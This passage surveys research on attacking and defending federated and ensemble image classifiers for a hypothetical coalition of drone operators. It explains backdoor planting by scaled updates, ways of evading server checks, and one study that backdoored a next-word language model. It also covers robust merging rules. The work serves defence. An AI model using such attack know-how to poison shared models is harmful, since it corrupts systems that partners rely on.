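Kim and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study how well a participant in federated learning can attack the others at inference time. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 simulated clients and trained for 150 rounds. Each client then used its own trained model to compute altered images and attacked every other client with them. For comparison, they simulated an outsider who trained a separate model and transferred attacks from it. Each attack took ten steps and could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 4.5.

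Kim and colleagues compared federated averaging with local training and personalised federated learning. In local training, each client learns only from its own images. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model but still lets it learn from the other clients. In the version the researchers used, the clients jointly train three component models, and each client blends them in proportions that suit its own data.

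| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by another client | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local training | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Federated averaging with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local training with adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

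Adversarial training raised accuracy against the outsider from 2% to 77%. Against another client, accuracy reached only 30%, because that client also has the hardened model and uses it to compute the attack. Combining adversarial training with personalised models raised accuracy against another client from 30% to 48%, which is the 60% relative gain that the paper reports.

Personalisation raises accuracy under insider attack by 18 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by 14. If every image counts equally, it improves overall accuracy only when more than 44% of images carry an insider's attack, a rate that no drone operator would expect. That threshold changes if missing a tank matters far more than misreading a truck. On a collection of celebrity portraits, however, personalisation raised accuracy under insider attack from 18% to 35% without reducing clean accuracy.

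Adversarial training hardly changed the measure of gradient alignment between clients in the personalised models (0.78 before, 0.85 after), so alignment does not fully explain the improvement. Training did affect how far an altered image had to move before each model's output changed. The average difference in this distance between two clients' models rose from 4.48 to 32.7, so an alteration just large enough to fool the attacker's own model was often the wrong size for the victim's.

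A partner can get some of the same benefit more simply by continuing to train the averaged, adversarially trained model on its own data. When Kim and colleagues let clients do this, the model's resistance rose to about the level of the personalised model. Accuracy on unaltered images eventually fell because the models began to overfit their local images. The five drone partners could easily try this after the last joint round.

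An insider could mount stronger attacks than those tested. With this kind of personalisation, every client receives all three component models and lacks only the proportions in which the victim combines them. Kim and colleagues tested attacks that combined the work of up to three clients, and personalised models with adversarial training largely withstood them, but these ten-step attacks are mild compared with AutoAttack. All the clients in the main experiments also trained honestly. According to *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024), personalised methods usually assume honest training, and false updates do more harm when the honest clients' data differ more. Kim and colleagues add that merging rules designed to resist false updates may not work with their method.

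### What later experiments added

An insider can be dangerous even without the final weights. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, studied clients that behave properly during training and afterwards build a substitute model from their own share of the data. An attacker could have the data but not the weights if the partners ran the shared model inside sealed software, or if an enemy stole E's photographs but not its classifier.

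They measured the transfer rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the substitute that also fool the shared model. They counted only images that both models had classified correctly before the attack. With CIFAR-10 divided among ten clients, one hostile client achieved a transfer rate of over 60%, and two together achieved 90%. With 100 clients, five hostile ones reached 70% with the help of standard techniques for making better use of a small data set. Those five held 5% of the data, which is also E's share of the drone images, but 5% of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 pictures and E has only 500.

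Li and colleagues found that averaging more clients in each round reduced transfer, as did greater differences between the clients' data. Neither helps five partners much, because they cannot average more than five updates and can hardly make their data differ on purpose.

In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of differences between clients' data, using a form of federated learning in which each client keeps a slightly different local model. At an attack strength of 8/255 and without a defence, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images stayed below 1%, even when the clients' data were dissimilar. Federated adversarial training raised accuracy to 78–84% with similar data, but only to 45–49% with dissimilar data. Adding a learned filter that weakens the most easily exploited parts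 of each image raised accuracy by another 5 to 9 points in the dissimilar case. These figures are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who measured distortion differently and gave attackers an exact copy of the averaged model.

Xiong and colleagues also link transfer to the similarity of two clients' data by proving an upper limit on how far the attacker's and the victim's losses can differ. An upper limit cannot show that dissimilar data protect anybody, and the accuracy of below 1% suggests that they don't. This is awkward for military partners, who cooperate because their data differ, as when D has seen snow and A has not. In this experiment, that kind of difference made adversarial training much less effective and gave the undefended model no useful protection.

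### Keeping the models separate

Partners can go further by keeping their models separate and pooling only their answers. Andreina and colleagues tested groups of 3, 5 and 7 models on CIFAR-10. Each owner trained a model on a separate share of the data and independently tuned the learning rate and two other training settings. In some groups, the models also differed in network design, optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) or learning-rate schedule. The group's answer was the average of its models' class probabilities.

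The attacker, who had no access to any of these models, trained several substitutes and used Common Weakness and two variants of it to look for alterations that fooled all of them. Each attack produced one altered version of each of the 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255. The baseline was an ordinary ensemble, a group of models all trained on the full data set with published settings. The table gives averages over five runs, with the range across the separately tuned groups.

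| Number of models | Ordinary ensemble: clean / robust | Separately tuned models: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% / 31% | 85–87% / 60–66% |
| 5 | 94% / 35% | 83–85% / 67–72% |
| 7 | 94% / 37% | 79–82% / 73–77% |

No ordinary ensemble exceeded 37% robust accuracy, while most separately tuned groups reached 60% to 80%. Andreina and colleagues describe 87% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy as a near-optimal compromise. None of the averages in their tables reaches both values, so five partners should plan for closer to 84% clean and 70% robust accuracy.

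A statistical analysis attributed 34.5 percentage points of robust accuracy to independent tuning and 2.9 to each additional model. The researchers were surprised to find that differences in network design, optimiser and schedule had no significant effect, which is encouraging for partners who have all bought the same software. However, the independently tuned models had also trained on separate shares of the data, whereas the members of the ordinary ensembles had all trained on the same images, so some of the 34.5 points may come from the split. Giving one partner more images of a certain class than another made no significant difference to robustness, but the shares were separate in both cases, so this test does not show how much the split itself contributed.

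The extended version, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024), also reports how closely the gradients of the substitutes and the real models aligned. For groups that varied everything, the similarity was 0.028 with three models, 0.029 with five and 0.020 with seven, while robust accuracy was 66%, 67% and 73%. The groups of seven fit the theory, since they had the lowest similarity and the highest robust accuracy, but both figures rose slightly between three and five models. About a third of the attacks still succeeded at a similarity of only 0.03, so low alignment evidently reduces the danger but does not remove it.

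Robust accuracy on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, started at about 94%, which left little room for improvement. Each extra model added 0.3 points, and independent tuning had no significant effect. The evidence for the large improvement therefore comes from only one data set of tiny photographs.

The experiment also leaves out E. All the models answered honestly, although a single false answer was enough to swing the average in the earlier example, and no attacker owned one of the models under attack, as E would. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the group averages the scores of A's model, with gradient (3, 4), and E's, with gradient (4, −3), and that the loss is −0.4 for both. An attack computed on E's model alone raises the pooled loss by 0.25, and one computed on both models raises it by 0.35, so the group still answers "tank" in either case. Real networks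 are much easier to push into a wrong answer, but how well E's attack would work on them is untested.

### One shared weakness or several different ones

A single averaged model gives all five partners the same weakness. Once E finds a disguise that works on its own copy, it knows the disguise will work on every other copy under the same conditions. In return, the partners get a classifier that has learned from all 10,000 images. With separate models, E can't be certain that its disguise will work on the other partners' models, but the partners then depend on a working radio link.

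They also need enough data. Kim and colleagues' clients reached only 38% clean accuracy when trained alone, and E, with its 500 photographs, would probably do badly too. A could train a usable model by itself, and perhaps B could. The smaller partners might have to pool their training first, which would leave the group with three different models instead of five.

If the partners mainly fear outsiders and can keep the weights secret, the results support using one averaged model with adversarial training. It was more accurate on clean inputs than the personalised version and resisted the outsider's attacks better (77% against 62%). It becomes a poor choice once an enemy captures a drone, because the enemy then has the model that all five partners use. If each partner had tuned its own copy after the joint training, a drone captured from C would give the enemy C's exact model but only an approximation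 of the other four.

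## Keeping hidden triggers out of a jointly trained model

A hostile partner, E, can use the joint training to plant a backdoor that makes the classifier label any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a bus. E then does not have to search the finished classifier for a disguise that works.

### How an update carries a backdoor

To plant the backdoor, E trains its copy on two sets of images at once. One contains ordinary photographs with correct labels, and the other contains marked tanks that E has labelled "bus". Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, describe the attacker's aim as finding the weights θ that minimise

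Σ *L*(*y*, *x*, θ) + Σ *L*(*y*′, *x*′, θ)

The first sum runs over ordinary images *x* with their correct classes *y* and keeps the model accurate. The second runs over marked images *x*′ with the attacker's chosen class *y*′ and trains the model to respond to the trigger. The two aims rarely conflict because marked tanks are a tiny part of what the model classifies.

Researchers measure a hidden trigger's effect by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A classifier can have a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 100%, but tests on photographs without the trigger measure only the clean accuracy.

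A trigger can be a pattern that the attacker inserts into the image file, such as a white square in one corner, or something in the scene, such as the colour of a car. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call a backdoor with a trigger in the scene "semantic" and consider it more dangerous, because nobody has to alter the image. An enemy could choose a camouflage pattern already painted on its tanks, and every copy of the classifier would then misread them without the enemy doing anything more.

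Averaging dilutes the backdoor, since the other four partners send updates without it. Suppose all five partners count equally, and one weight is 0.25 but must be 0.45 for E's backdoor to work. Late in training, the honest partners' changes are small and roughly cancel out. If E sends its change of +0.20, the weight moves by only a fifth of that, to 0.29. If E sends +1.00, the weight moves to 0.45. By multiplying its whole update by five, E replaces the shared model with its own, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the method model replacement.

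If the server weights partners by their number of images, E has a share of only 5% and must multiply its update by 20. But E reports its own image count, and if it claimed 9,500 images instead of 500, its share would rise to half.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated participants, ten of whom trained in each round. They wanted the shared model to classify cars with a certain feature as birds, and tried green paint, racing stripes and a striped wall in the background. Only the attacker had such pictures. He trained on 9 to 27 of them, depending on the feature, mixed with 640 ordinary ones, and sent a single update, multiplied by 100. The shared model then classified almost all test pictures with the feature as birds, and its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The test was narrow, since the pictures with the feature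 were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs.

The backdoor faded as the honest participants kept training. The version triggered by green cars faded faster than the one triggered by striped walls, perhaps because other participants had pictures of similar cars. A backdoor triggered by a mark that no honest partner has photographed should therefore last longer, and one planted in the final round won't fade because no training follows it.

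The same researchers trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. Eight attackers were enough to make it complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word half the time. Many more attackers were needed if they tampered only with their training data. The paper's introduction gives 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of users, which would be about 2,000.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), written as part of DAIS ITA, studied a more constrained attacker. One of ten participants was hostile and could not see the others' current updates. All ten had similar data, which should make a false update stand out. The attacker wanted the shared model to label one FashionMNIST picture of a sandal as a sneaker, and had no trigger that would work on other pictures. He multiplied his update by ten, and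 after three rounds the model was highly confident in the wrong answer, while its general accuracy developed normally.

A server could have caught this simple attack in every round by testing each update on labelled pictures or measuring its distance from the others. The researchers then added two penalties to the attacker's training, one for errors on ordinary pictures and one for distance from the other participants' average update in the previous round. An attacker can work out that average from the shared model he receives every round and his own contribution. With these penalties, his update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds when the tolerance was 10 percentage points. A refined version, which alternated between planting the error and hiding it, escaped both checks in almost every round. Tools that show which parts of a picture a network relies on gave nearly identical results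 for clean and poisoned models.

Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's data, without multiplying the update, had no effect. This suggests that an enemy who stages decoys for D's cameras is less dangerous than one who controls D's training computer, although later experiments without a server are less reassuring.

In *Targeted Poisoning Attacks In Coalition Systems Under Incomplete Model Information*, presented at DAIS ITA's annual meeting, Chakraborty, Alzantot and colleagues (2019) described targeted poisoning as a threat to coalitions. They warned that merging rules designed to withstand arbitrary false updates did not stop it.

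### Clipping updates and adding noise

Norm clipping, the simplest defence, limits the length of each update. The server chooses a maximum length *S* and shortens every longer update to it:

*u*′ = *u* · min(1, *S* / ‖*u*‖)

For *S* = 1, clipping shrinks an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). The update's direction stays the same, so clipping does not remove a backdoor, but it stops an attacker from replacing the model in a single round.

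This helps less when there are fewer participants. With equal weights, one of five partners can move the shared model by up to *S*/5 per round, whereas one of 10,000 phones can move it by at most *S*/10,000. Suppose a backdoor requires a total shift of 4*S*, and the honest updates neither help nor hinder it. E needs 20 rounds, and a single phone would need 40,000. Training may well last 100 rounds but not 40,000. A smaller *S* would slow E down, but it would also slow the honest partners' learning.

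Clipping is more useful against a partner that wants to cancel out the others' contributions. In *Power to the Clients*, Alipour and Amiri (2025) simulated five clients, each with only two of ten image classes. The hostile client inferred the others' contributions from the change in the shared model and subtracted them in the next round. The final model was almost the same as one that client would have trained alone. The method assumes a server that simply adds up all the updates. To cancel four updates that point in similar directions, the hostile client would need to send one about four times as long, which a server that clips would shorten.

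After clipping, the server can also add random noise to the merged weights to mask the small, precise changes that make a trigger work. To hide one participant's contribution, the noise must be about as large as the most that participant can contribute. That maximum is *S*/5 for the drone partners, 2,000 times what it would be among 10,000 phones. Noise this large would also hide an honest partner's contribution, which is no larger than E's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this kind of protection only partly reduced their attack and made the model less accurate at its main task.

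### Taking the median or trimming the extremes

A server that can see the individual updates can replace the average with a rule that extreme values hardly affect. The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately and takes the middle one of the partners' values. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. (Partners can apply the same rule to class probabilities when they pool answers.)

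Suppose the honest partners A to D return 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40 for one weight. The trimmed mean here discards the highest and lowest values.

| Value that E sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 20.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −100 | −19.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

E can no longer set the weight to any value it likes, but it can still choose any result between 0.20 and 0.30. Neither rule in this form depends on how many images a partner has, so E gains nothing by overstating its image count. But this also means that A's 4,000 photographs count no more than E's 500.

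Even a shift of 0.05 can do harm, because a network has many weights and E can push each of them in the direction that suits the backdoor. Bhagoji and colleagues beat the median without multiplying the hostile update. In 11 of 14 rounds, the shared model labelled the sandal a sneaker with a probability close to 0.9. Fenaux and colleagues describe the same weakness in median of means, a related rule that averages the updates in random groups and then takes the median of the group averages.

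### Choosing one representative update

Krum compares whole updates. If *n* partners take part and up to *f* of them may be false, the server adds up the distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It then adopts the update with the lowest total and ignores the rest. The rule requires more than 2*f* + 2 participants, so tolerating one false partner takes at least five participants and tolerating two takes at least seven. If jamming cuts off one of five partners, the remaining four are too few to meet the requirement for even one false partner.

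For *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, each score is the sum of two distances. The table represents each update as a single number.

| Partner | Update | Score when E sends 0.60 | Score when E sends 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.60 or 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If E sends 0.60, Krum picks A's update and E has no influence. But if E sends a value in the middle of the others, Krum uses only E's update. Real updates have millions of values, so a hostile one can resemble the honest ones closely enough to be selected while still carrying a backdoor. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment with ten participants, Krum selected the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds.

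The mathematical proofs for Krum and the median show only that training will settle on a useful model despite false updates. Someone planting a backdoor also wants a useful model, so the proofs do not rule out a backdoor. Bhagoji and colleagues add that neural networks do not meet the conditions of the proofs.

### DAIS ITA's own defence

DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* combines clipping with top-k sparsification, which keeps only the *k* largest values in an update and sets the others to zero. For *k* = 2, the update (0.5, −0.1, 0.02, 0.8, −0.3) becomes (0.5, 0, 0, 0.8, 0). Clipping this from length 0.94 to 0.5 gives roughly (0.27, 0, 0, 0.42, 0). An attacker can then change only a few weights per round, and only by a limited amount, so he can no longer spread a backdoor thinly over the whole network in one update. He can still choose which weights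 to change, and can pick different ones in the next round.

DAIS ITA describes the defence as provable and reports a large-scale evaluation that included colluding attackers. The summary gives no attack success rates and puts the work at readiness level 3, which on the usual nine-step scale means an experimental proof of concept. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks for 13 defences, but not for this one. As with clipping alone, the limit on E's influence shrinks as the number of participants grows, so a proof that is reassuring for thousands of phones may guarantee little for five armed forces.

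### Honest partners who look like attackers

In the Krum example, D has the highest score of the four honest partners, so Krum would never choose its update. If D's update differs because only D has photographed vehicles in snow, the shared classifier will not learn to recognise them. Taking the median has the same effect when only D moves a certain weight. Testing each update on labelled photographs doesn't solve the problem either, because D's update may appear to make the model worse if A's test photographs show no snow.

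A stricter threshold would not help. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates varied enough for an attacker to hide a malicious one among them, so the server would exclude D before it excluded a careful E.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) let the server learn how much weight to give each participant. In each step, the server looks for the weights that most reduce the participants' combined loss, with a cap on each weight and a limit on how many participants can have any. They tested this on handwritten digits with very uneven data, while 40% of the participants tried to ruin the model. The honest participants soon received stable weights, and the hostile ones received almost no weight.

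The method's guarantee requires at least 2*f* + 2 participants, so five partners could again tolerate one dishonest partner. With a limit of four, however, the server would leave out a partner in every round even if all five were honest, and that partner could still be D. Like an honest participant, an attacker who plants a backdoor wants a low loss on ordinary images, so he is harder to detect than an attacker who wants to ruin the model.

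### Secure aggregation hides what the server must inspect

Secure aggregation, which shows the host only the sum of the updates, can hide each update behind a mask that cancels out in the sum. Suppose B's value is 0.30 and C's is 0.10. They agree on a secret random number, say 7, which B adds and C subtracts. The host receives 7.30 and −6.90, which add up to the correct 0.40, but it cannot work out either original value from them.

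Under secure aggregation, the server sees only masked values, so it cannot find their median, discard the extremes or measure distances between them. The partners therefore have to choose between secure aggregation and the ordinary forms of the rules that need these operations. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation also prevents the server from finding out who sent a harmful update.

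Clipping is an exception. According to Fenaux and colleagues, each participant can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that its update is no longer than *S* without revealing anything else about the update. DAIS ITA likewise suggests combining its defence with secure aggregation. But small groups benefit less from clipping than from any of the other rules.

Secure aggregation protects individual updates less among five partners than it would among thousands of phones. A partner can subtract its own update from the sum, and if three others share theirs with it, it can calculate the fifth. This gives the partners a good reason to let the server see individual updates. They could run the server jointly or have inspectors from all five nations watch it.

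### Defences that survive an attacker who knows them

Many published tests use an attacker who ignores the defence. Fenaux and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who accounts for it, knows the merging rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending his own. An intruder in A's server would have this information, but E would normally see only the result of the previous round.

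Defences differ in the size of the deviation they stop. Clipping, medians and outlier detection work against updates that lie far from the honest average, but let small deviations through. Retraining the merged model on a few trusted images, a method also used to clean a finished model, erases weak backdoors but not strong ones. An attacker who faces only one of these defences can choose a deviation it misses. If the partners use both, the attacker needs a deviation small enough to pass the merging rule and large enough to survive retraining. If the two defences are well matched, no such deviation may exist.

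To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them hostile. They counted a defence as broken once the attack success rate reached about half. They used 2,000 trusted images (4% of the total) for retraining. FLAME discards updates that point in an unusual direction, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics measures distance in three ways and keeps the 30% of updates that score best. If eight hostile clients did not break a defence, the table gives the results with eight.

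| Merging rule | Hostile clients needed | Attack success | Hostile clients needed after retraining | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 99.6% | 1 | 87% | 79% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 85% | 79% |
| Krum | 1 | 97% | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
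| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |

Every merging rule failed when used alone, most of them against one or two hostile clients out of 20. Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics worked when combined with retraining. These combinations also worked when the clients had dissimilar data, but clean accuracy then fell to between 70% and 74%.

Some of the defenses that survived gave only partial protection. With Multi-Metrics and retraining, the model still misread 36% of the images with the trigger, which may be enough for an enemy trying to get tanks past the drones. FLAME with retraining held attack success to 14%, but its clean accuracy was about eight percentage points below the undefended model's 83%.

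The evidence also comes from the team that proposed the defence. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a merging rule is also the best attack on that rule combined with retraining, and they tested the combinations on that basis. They conjecture that a combination can close the gap completely, but another team may still find an attack that gets through.

For the drone partners, 4% of all images would be 400 photographs, which A could supply. The photographs would have to be free of the trigger, so A would have to be honest. They should also include snow so that the classifier still recognises vehicles in it. The merging rules are harder to apply here. Multi-Metrics would keep only one or two of five updates, and Krum's requirement allows for only one false partner. The experiment had eight hostile clients out of 20, the same proportion as two out of five, but it does not show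 that two hostile partners out of five would fail.

### Training without a server

Without a server, each partner has to judge its neighbours' updates alone. DAIS ITA took up this problem early, with the poisoning experiments by Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty in *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*. *Investigating the robustness of peer-to-peer machine learning* (2019) summarises their work for the programme.

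*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) examines backdoors on several network layouts. With 5% of the participants hostile, the attack succeeded 42% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean data by no more than 2%, according to Northeastern University, the researchers' employer. In a group of five, a single hostile partner makes up 20% of the participants. The attacker could strengthen the attack by crashing a few other participants, which an enemy on a battlefield might do by jamming them.

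How far and how fast a backdoor spreads also depends on which partner plants it. If the five partners are connected in a line from A to E, a backdoor planted by C can reach all the others in two exchanges, while one planted by E needs four. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) measures this effect with a score. For each honest participant, the score adds up, over all rounds, the share of its model that flows from hostile participants along any path, and these totals are then averaged across the honest participants. With the paper's standard averaging weights, the score for the line after two rounds is 0.33 if C is hostile and 0.19 if E is.

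A further test used BALANCE, a defence in which each participant accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own. Four of the 20 participants were hostile. In a randomly connected network, the attack success rate was 39.2% when the attackers held the positions used in the original BALANCE study, and 99.8% when they held the positions with the highest combined score. In a ring, the same change raised the rate from 16.0% to 82.4%. The attackers mislabelled a fifth of their own training images and did not multiply their updates, so tampering with data alone can be enough for an attack to succeed.

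Partners can calculate the score from the network map before training starts, so they can use it for defence. The drone partners would know from it to inspect C's computers first, or to add links. When every participant is connected to every other, position makes no difference. The calculation assumes that the links stay the same throughout, which partners in ad-hoc groupings cannot guarantee.

A hostile partner in such a network can also send different updates to different neighbours. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, DFL-C, that prevents this. Before merging, all participants agree on a common set of updates, so every honest one ends the round with the same model. The system needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, so a network of five partners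 can tolerate one.

Suppose E sends one version of its update to A and B and another to C and D. Each partner repeats to the rest what it has received, and the group accepts an update only if four of the five confirm the same version. Only two partners received each version, so even if E confirms both, neither gets more than three confirmations and the group leaves E's update out. DFL-C also gives each partner a trust score, which falls when the partner's updates lie far from the others' or change abruptly from round to round. Updates from partners with higher scores get more weight in the merged model.

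In tests with ten participants, attack success stayed near zero under both DFL-C and BALANCE. This is far below the 99.8% reported above for BALANCE, but here at most one in five of each participant's neighbours was hostile, and nobody had chosen the attackers' positions for maximum effect. DFL-C had a clear advantage when data were very dissimilar and some participants mislabelled their images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 46% accuracy, while the models trained with BALANCE averaged 36% and ranged from 19% to 48%. Partners using BALANCE could therefore disagree about the same vehicle because one had a much worse model.

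Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small network and seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones. This delay hardly matters on small Raspberry Pi computers, which took one to four hours to train each round, but it could matter on the faster machines, which took only 3 to 10 seconds.

The researchers have not tested an attacker who adapts to the trust score, and they acknowledge that a sudden but legitimate change in a partner's data will lower that partner's score. D would lose influence just when its drones first operate in snow. The system tolerates late messages that eventually arrive, but the wait can be long. If an enemy jams D and E stays silent, only three updates reach the group, and the group cannot finish the round until D's link comes back.

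## Combining partners' answers when some may be false

When partners keep separate models and pool only their answers, there is no joint training for E to poison. E can still lie about a single photograph, as it did when its false answer changed the group's answer from "tank" to "truck".

### What the merging rule has to withstand

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Dhasade and colleagues say they were the first to define this problem formally. Of *n* partners, up to *f*, always fewer than half, may send false probabilities. The server does not know which partners these are, and they may change from one input to the next. It needs a merging rule that gives the right class as often as possible, even when these partners choose the most harmful answers.

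The server can't rely on a partner's record because different partners may lie at different times. Some earlier methods track each participant over many rounds and trust it less once it has misbehaved. E could defeat such a method by answering honestly for months and then lying about one column of tanks. The record would also be misleading if intruders controlled B's computers one day and D's the next.

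The group will misread some images even when every partner is honest. If all five classifiers mistake a tank under a tarpaulin for a truck, no merging rule can help. On other images, false answers can change the answer the honest group would have given. Dhasade and colleagues call the share of these images the robustness gap, and show that the total error under attack is at most the honest group's error plus this gap.

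The form of the answers also matters. A network computes raw scores, which can be any size, before converting them to probabilities. COPUR, an earlier defence, merges these raw scores, and in tests by Dhasade and colleagues its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to chance when lying partners exaggerated their scores. If partners send probabilities instead, the most E can do is put 1 on a wrong class. The server should therefore reject any answer that contains a negative number or doesn't sum to 1.

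### Trimming five answers

The server can apply the trimmed mean to the probabilities for each class, discarding *f* values at each end. Here E lies and the partners have assumed *f* = 1:

| Partner | Tank | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
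| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the tank column, the server discards A's 0.7 and E's 0 and averages 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The group now reports a tank. No other lie would work better for E on this image, because E has already given the most extreme scores possible in both columns that matter. A single liar among the other four partners would also fail.

Now suppose D joins E and also sends (0, 1, 0). The partners would have to trim two values at each end, which leaves only the median of the five. The medians are 0.4 for tank and 0.5 for truck, both C's honest values, so the group reports a truck. D and E succeeded because one of the three honest models happened to be wrong.

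If no more than *f* partners lie, trimming keeps the result for each class between the lowest and highest honest values. So if every honest partner gives "tank" more than 0.5, the group will answer "tank" whatever the liars send.

### A small error can change the answer

Researchers usually judge a robust averaging rule by how close its result comes to the average of the honest contributions. This test suits a quantity such as the distance to a target, where a small error does little harm, but a classifier reports only the class with the highest probability, so a tiny error in the probabilities can change its answer.

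Dhasade and colleagues give a counterexample with three honest models and a small number ε between 0 and 1/6. The models return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (½, ½ − 3ε, 3ε), which average to (½, ½ − ε, ε). A merging rule that produced (½ − ε, ½, ε) would be only √2 · ε from the average, but it would select the second class instead of the first.

For ε = 0.01, the honest average is 0.50 for tank, 0.49 for truck and 0.01 for bus, while the estimate is 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01. The distance between them is 0.014, and a smaller ε brings them arbitrarily close, but truck still scores highest in the estimate instead of tank. To guarantee the right answer, the estimate must be close to the honest average and the winning class must have a sufficient lead.

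### How large the lead must be

The theorem that Dhasade and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean compares two quantities. The margin is the difference between the two highest class probabilities in the average of all *n* truthful answers. The disagreement σ measures how far the truthful answers spread around that average: it is their standard deviation, calculated for each class, and the theorem uses the largest one. False answers cannot change the group's answer if

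margin > 2 · ( √(κ*n* / (*n* − *f*)) + √(*f* / (*n* − *f*)) ) · σ

where κ = 6*f* / (*n* − 2*f*) · (1 + *f* / (*n* − 2*f*)).

The robustness gap is therefore no larger than the share of images on which the margin falls short of this bound.

The first square root limits the difference between the trimmed mean and the honest partners' average. The second limits the error from losing the lying partners' truthful answers, which would have been part of the average. Together they limit how far any class probability can move. The factor of 2 accounts for the attacker's ability to lower the leading class and raise the runner-up at the same time, so each may move by at most half the margin.

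For five partners and one liar, κ = 6/3 · (1 + 1/3) = 2.67. The first root is √(2.67 · 5/4) = 1.83 and the second is √(1/4) = 0.5, so the margin must exceed 2 · 2.33 = 4.65 times σ. For two liars, κ = 12 · (1 + 2) = 36, the roots are √60 = 7.75 and √(2/3) = 0.82, and the factor is 17.1. The same sum for other groups gives:

| Partners | Liars | κ | The margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.67 | 4.7 σ |
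| 4 | 1 | 4.50 | 6.1 σ |
| 5 | 2 | 36.0 | 17.1 σ |
| 7 | 2 | 6.67 | 7.4 σ |
| 17 | 4 | 3.85 | 5.6 σ |

In the drone example, the truthful answers average 0.56 for tank and 0.34 for truck, so the margin is 0.22, and σ is 0.102. With one liar, the theorem guarantees the answer only if the margin is at least 0.47, so it gives no guarantee for this image, although the direct calculation above showed that no single liar could change the answer. The theorem is conservative because it must hold for every possible set of answers with the same σ.

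Two liars would require a margin of 1.75, but a margin can never exceed 1. With five partners, the theorem can protect against two liars only when σ is below about 0.06, meaning that the honest models nearly agree. The partners need one another least on such photographs. Adding two honest partners would lower the factor for two liars from 17.1 to 7.4. If an enemy jams one of the five partners, the factor for a single liar rises from 4.7 to 6.1, and the theorem no longer covers two liars.

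The server can't check the condition during an operation, because the margin and σ depend on truthful answers and it may have received false ones. Beforehand, the partners can count how many photographs in a joint test set meet the condition for *f* = 1 and *f* = 2. In experiments, the error rate fell as the ratio of margin to σ rose.

Differences between the partners' models help against altered inputs, but they are a disadvantage here. They increase σ, and the more the honest partners disagree, the more easily a lying partner can change the result.

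### A merging rule that learns

A fixed rule such as the trimmed mean treats every class alike, but a neural network could learn from examples that some patterns of answers are suspicious. Dhasade and colleagues chose a design called DeepSet. It passes each partner's answer through the same small network, averages the results, and passes the average through a second small network, which outputs the final probabilities. The order of the answers makes no difference, so the network doesn't have to learn separately that E may lie, that D may lie, and so on.

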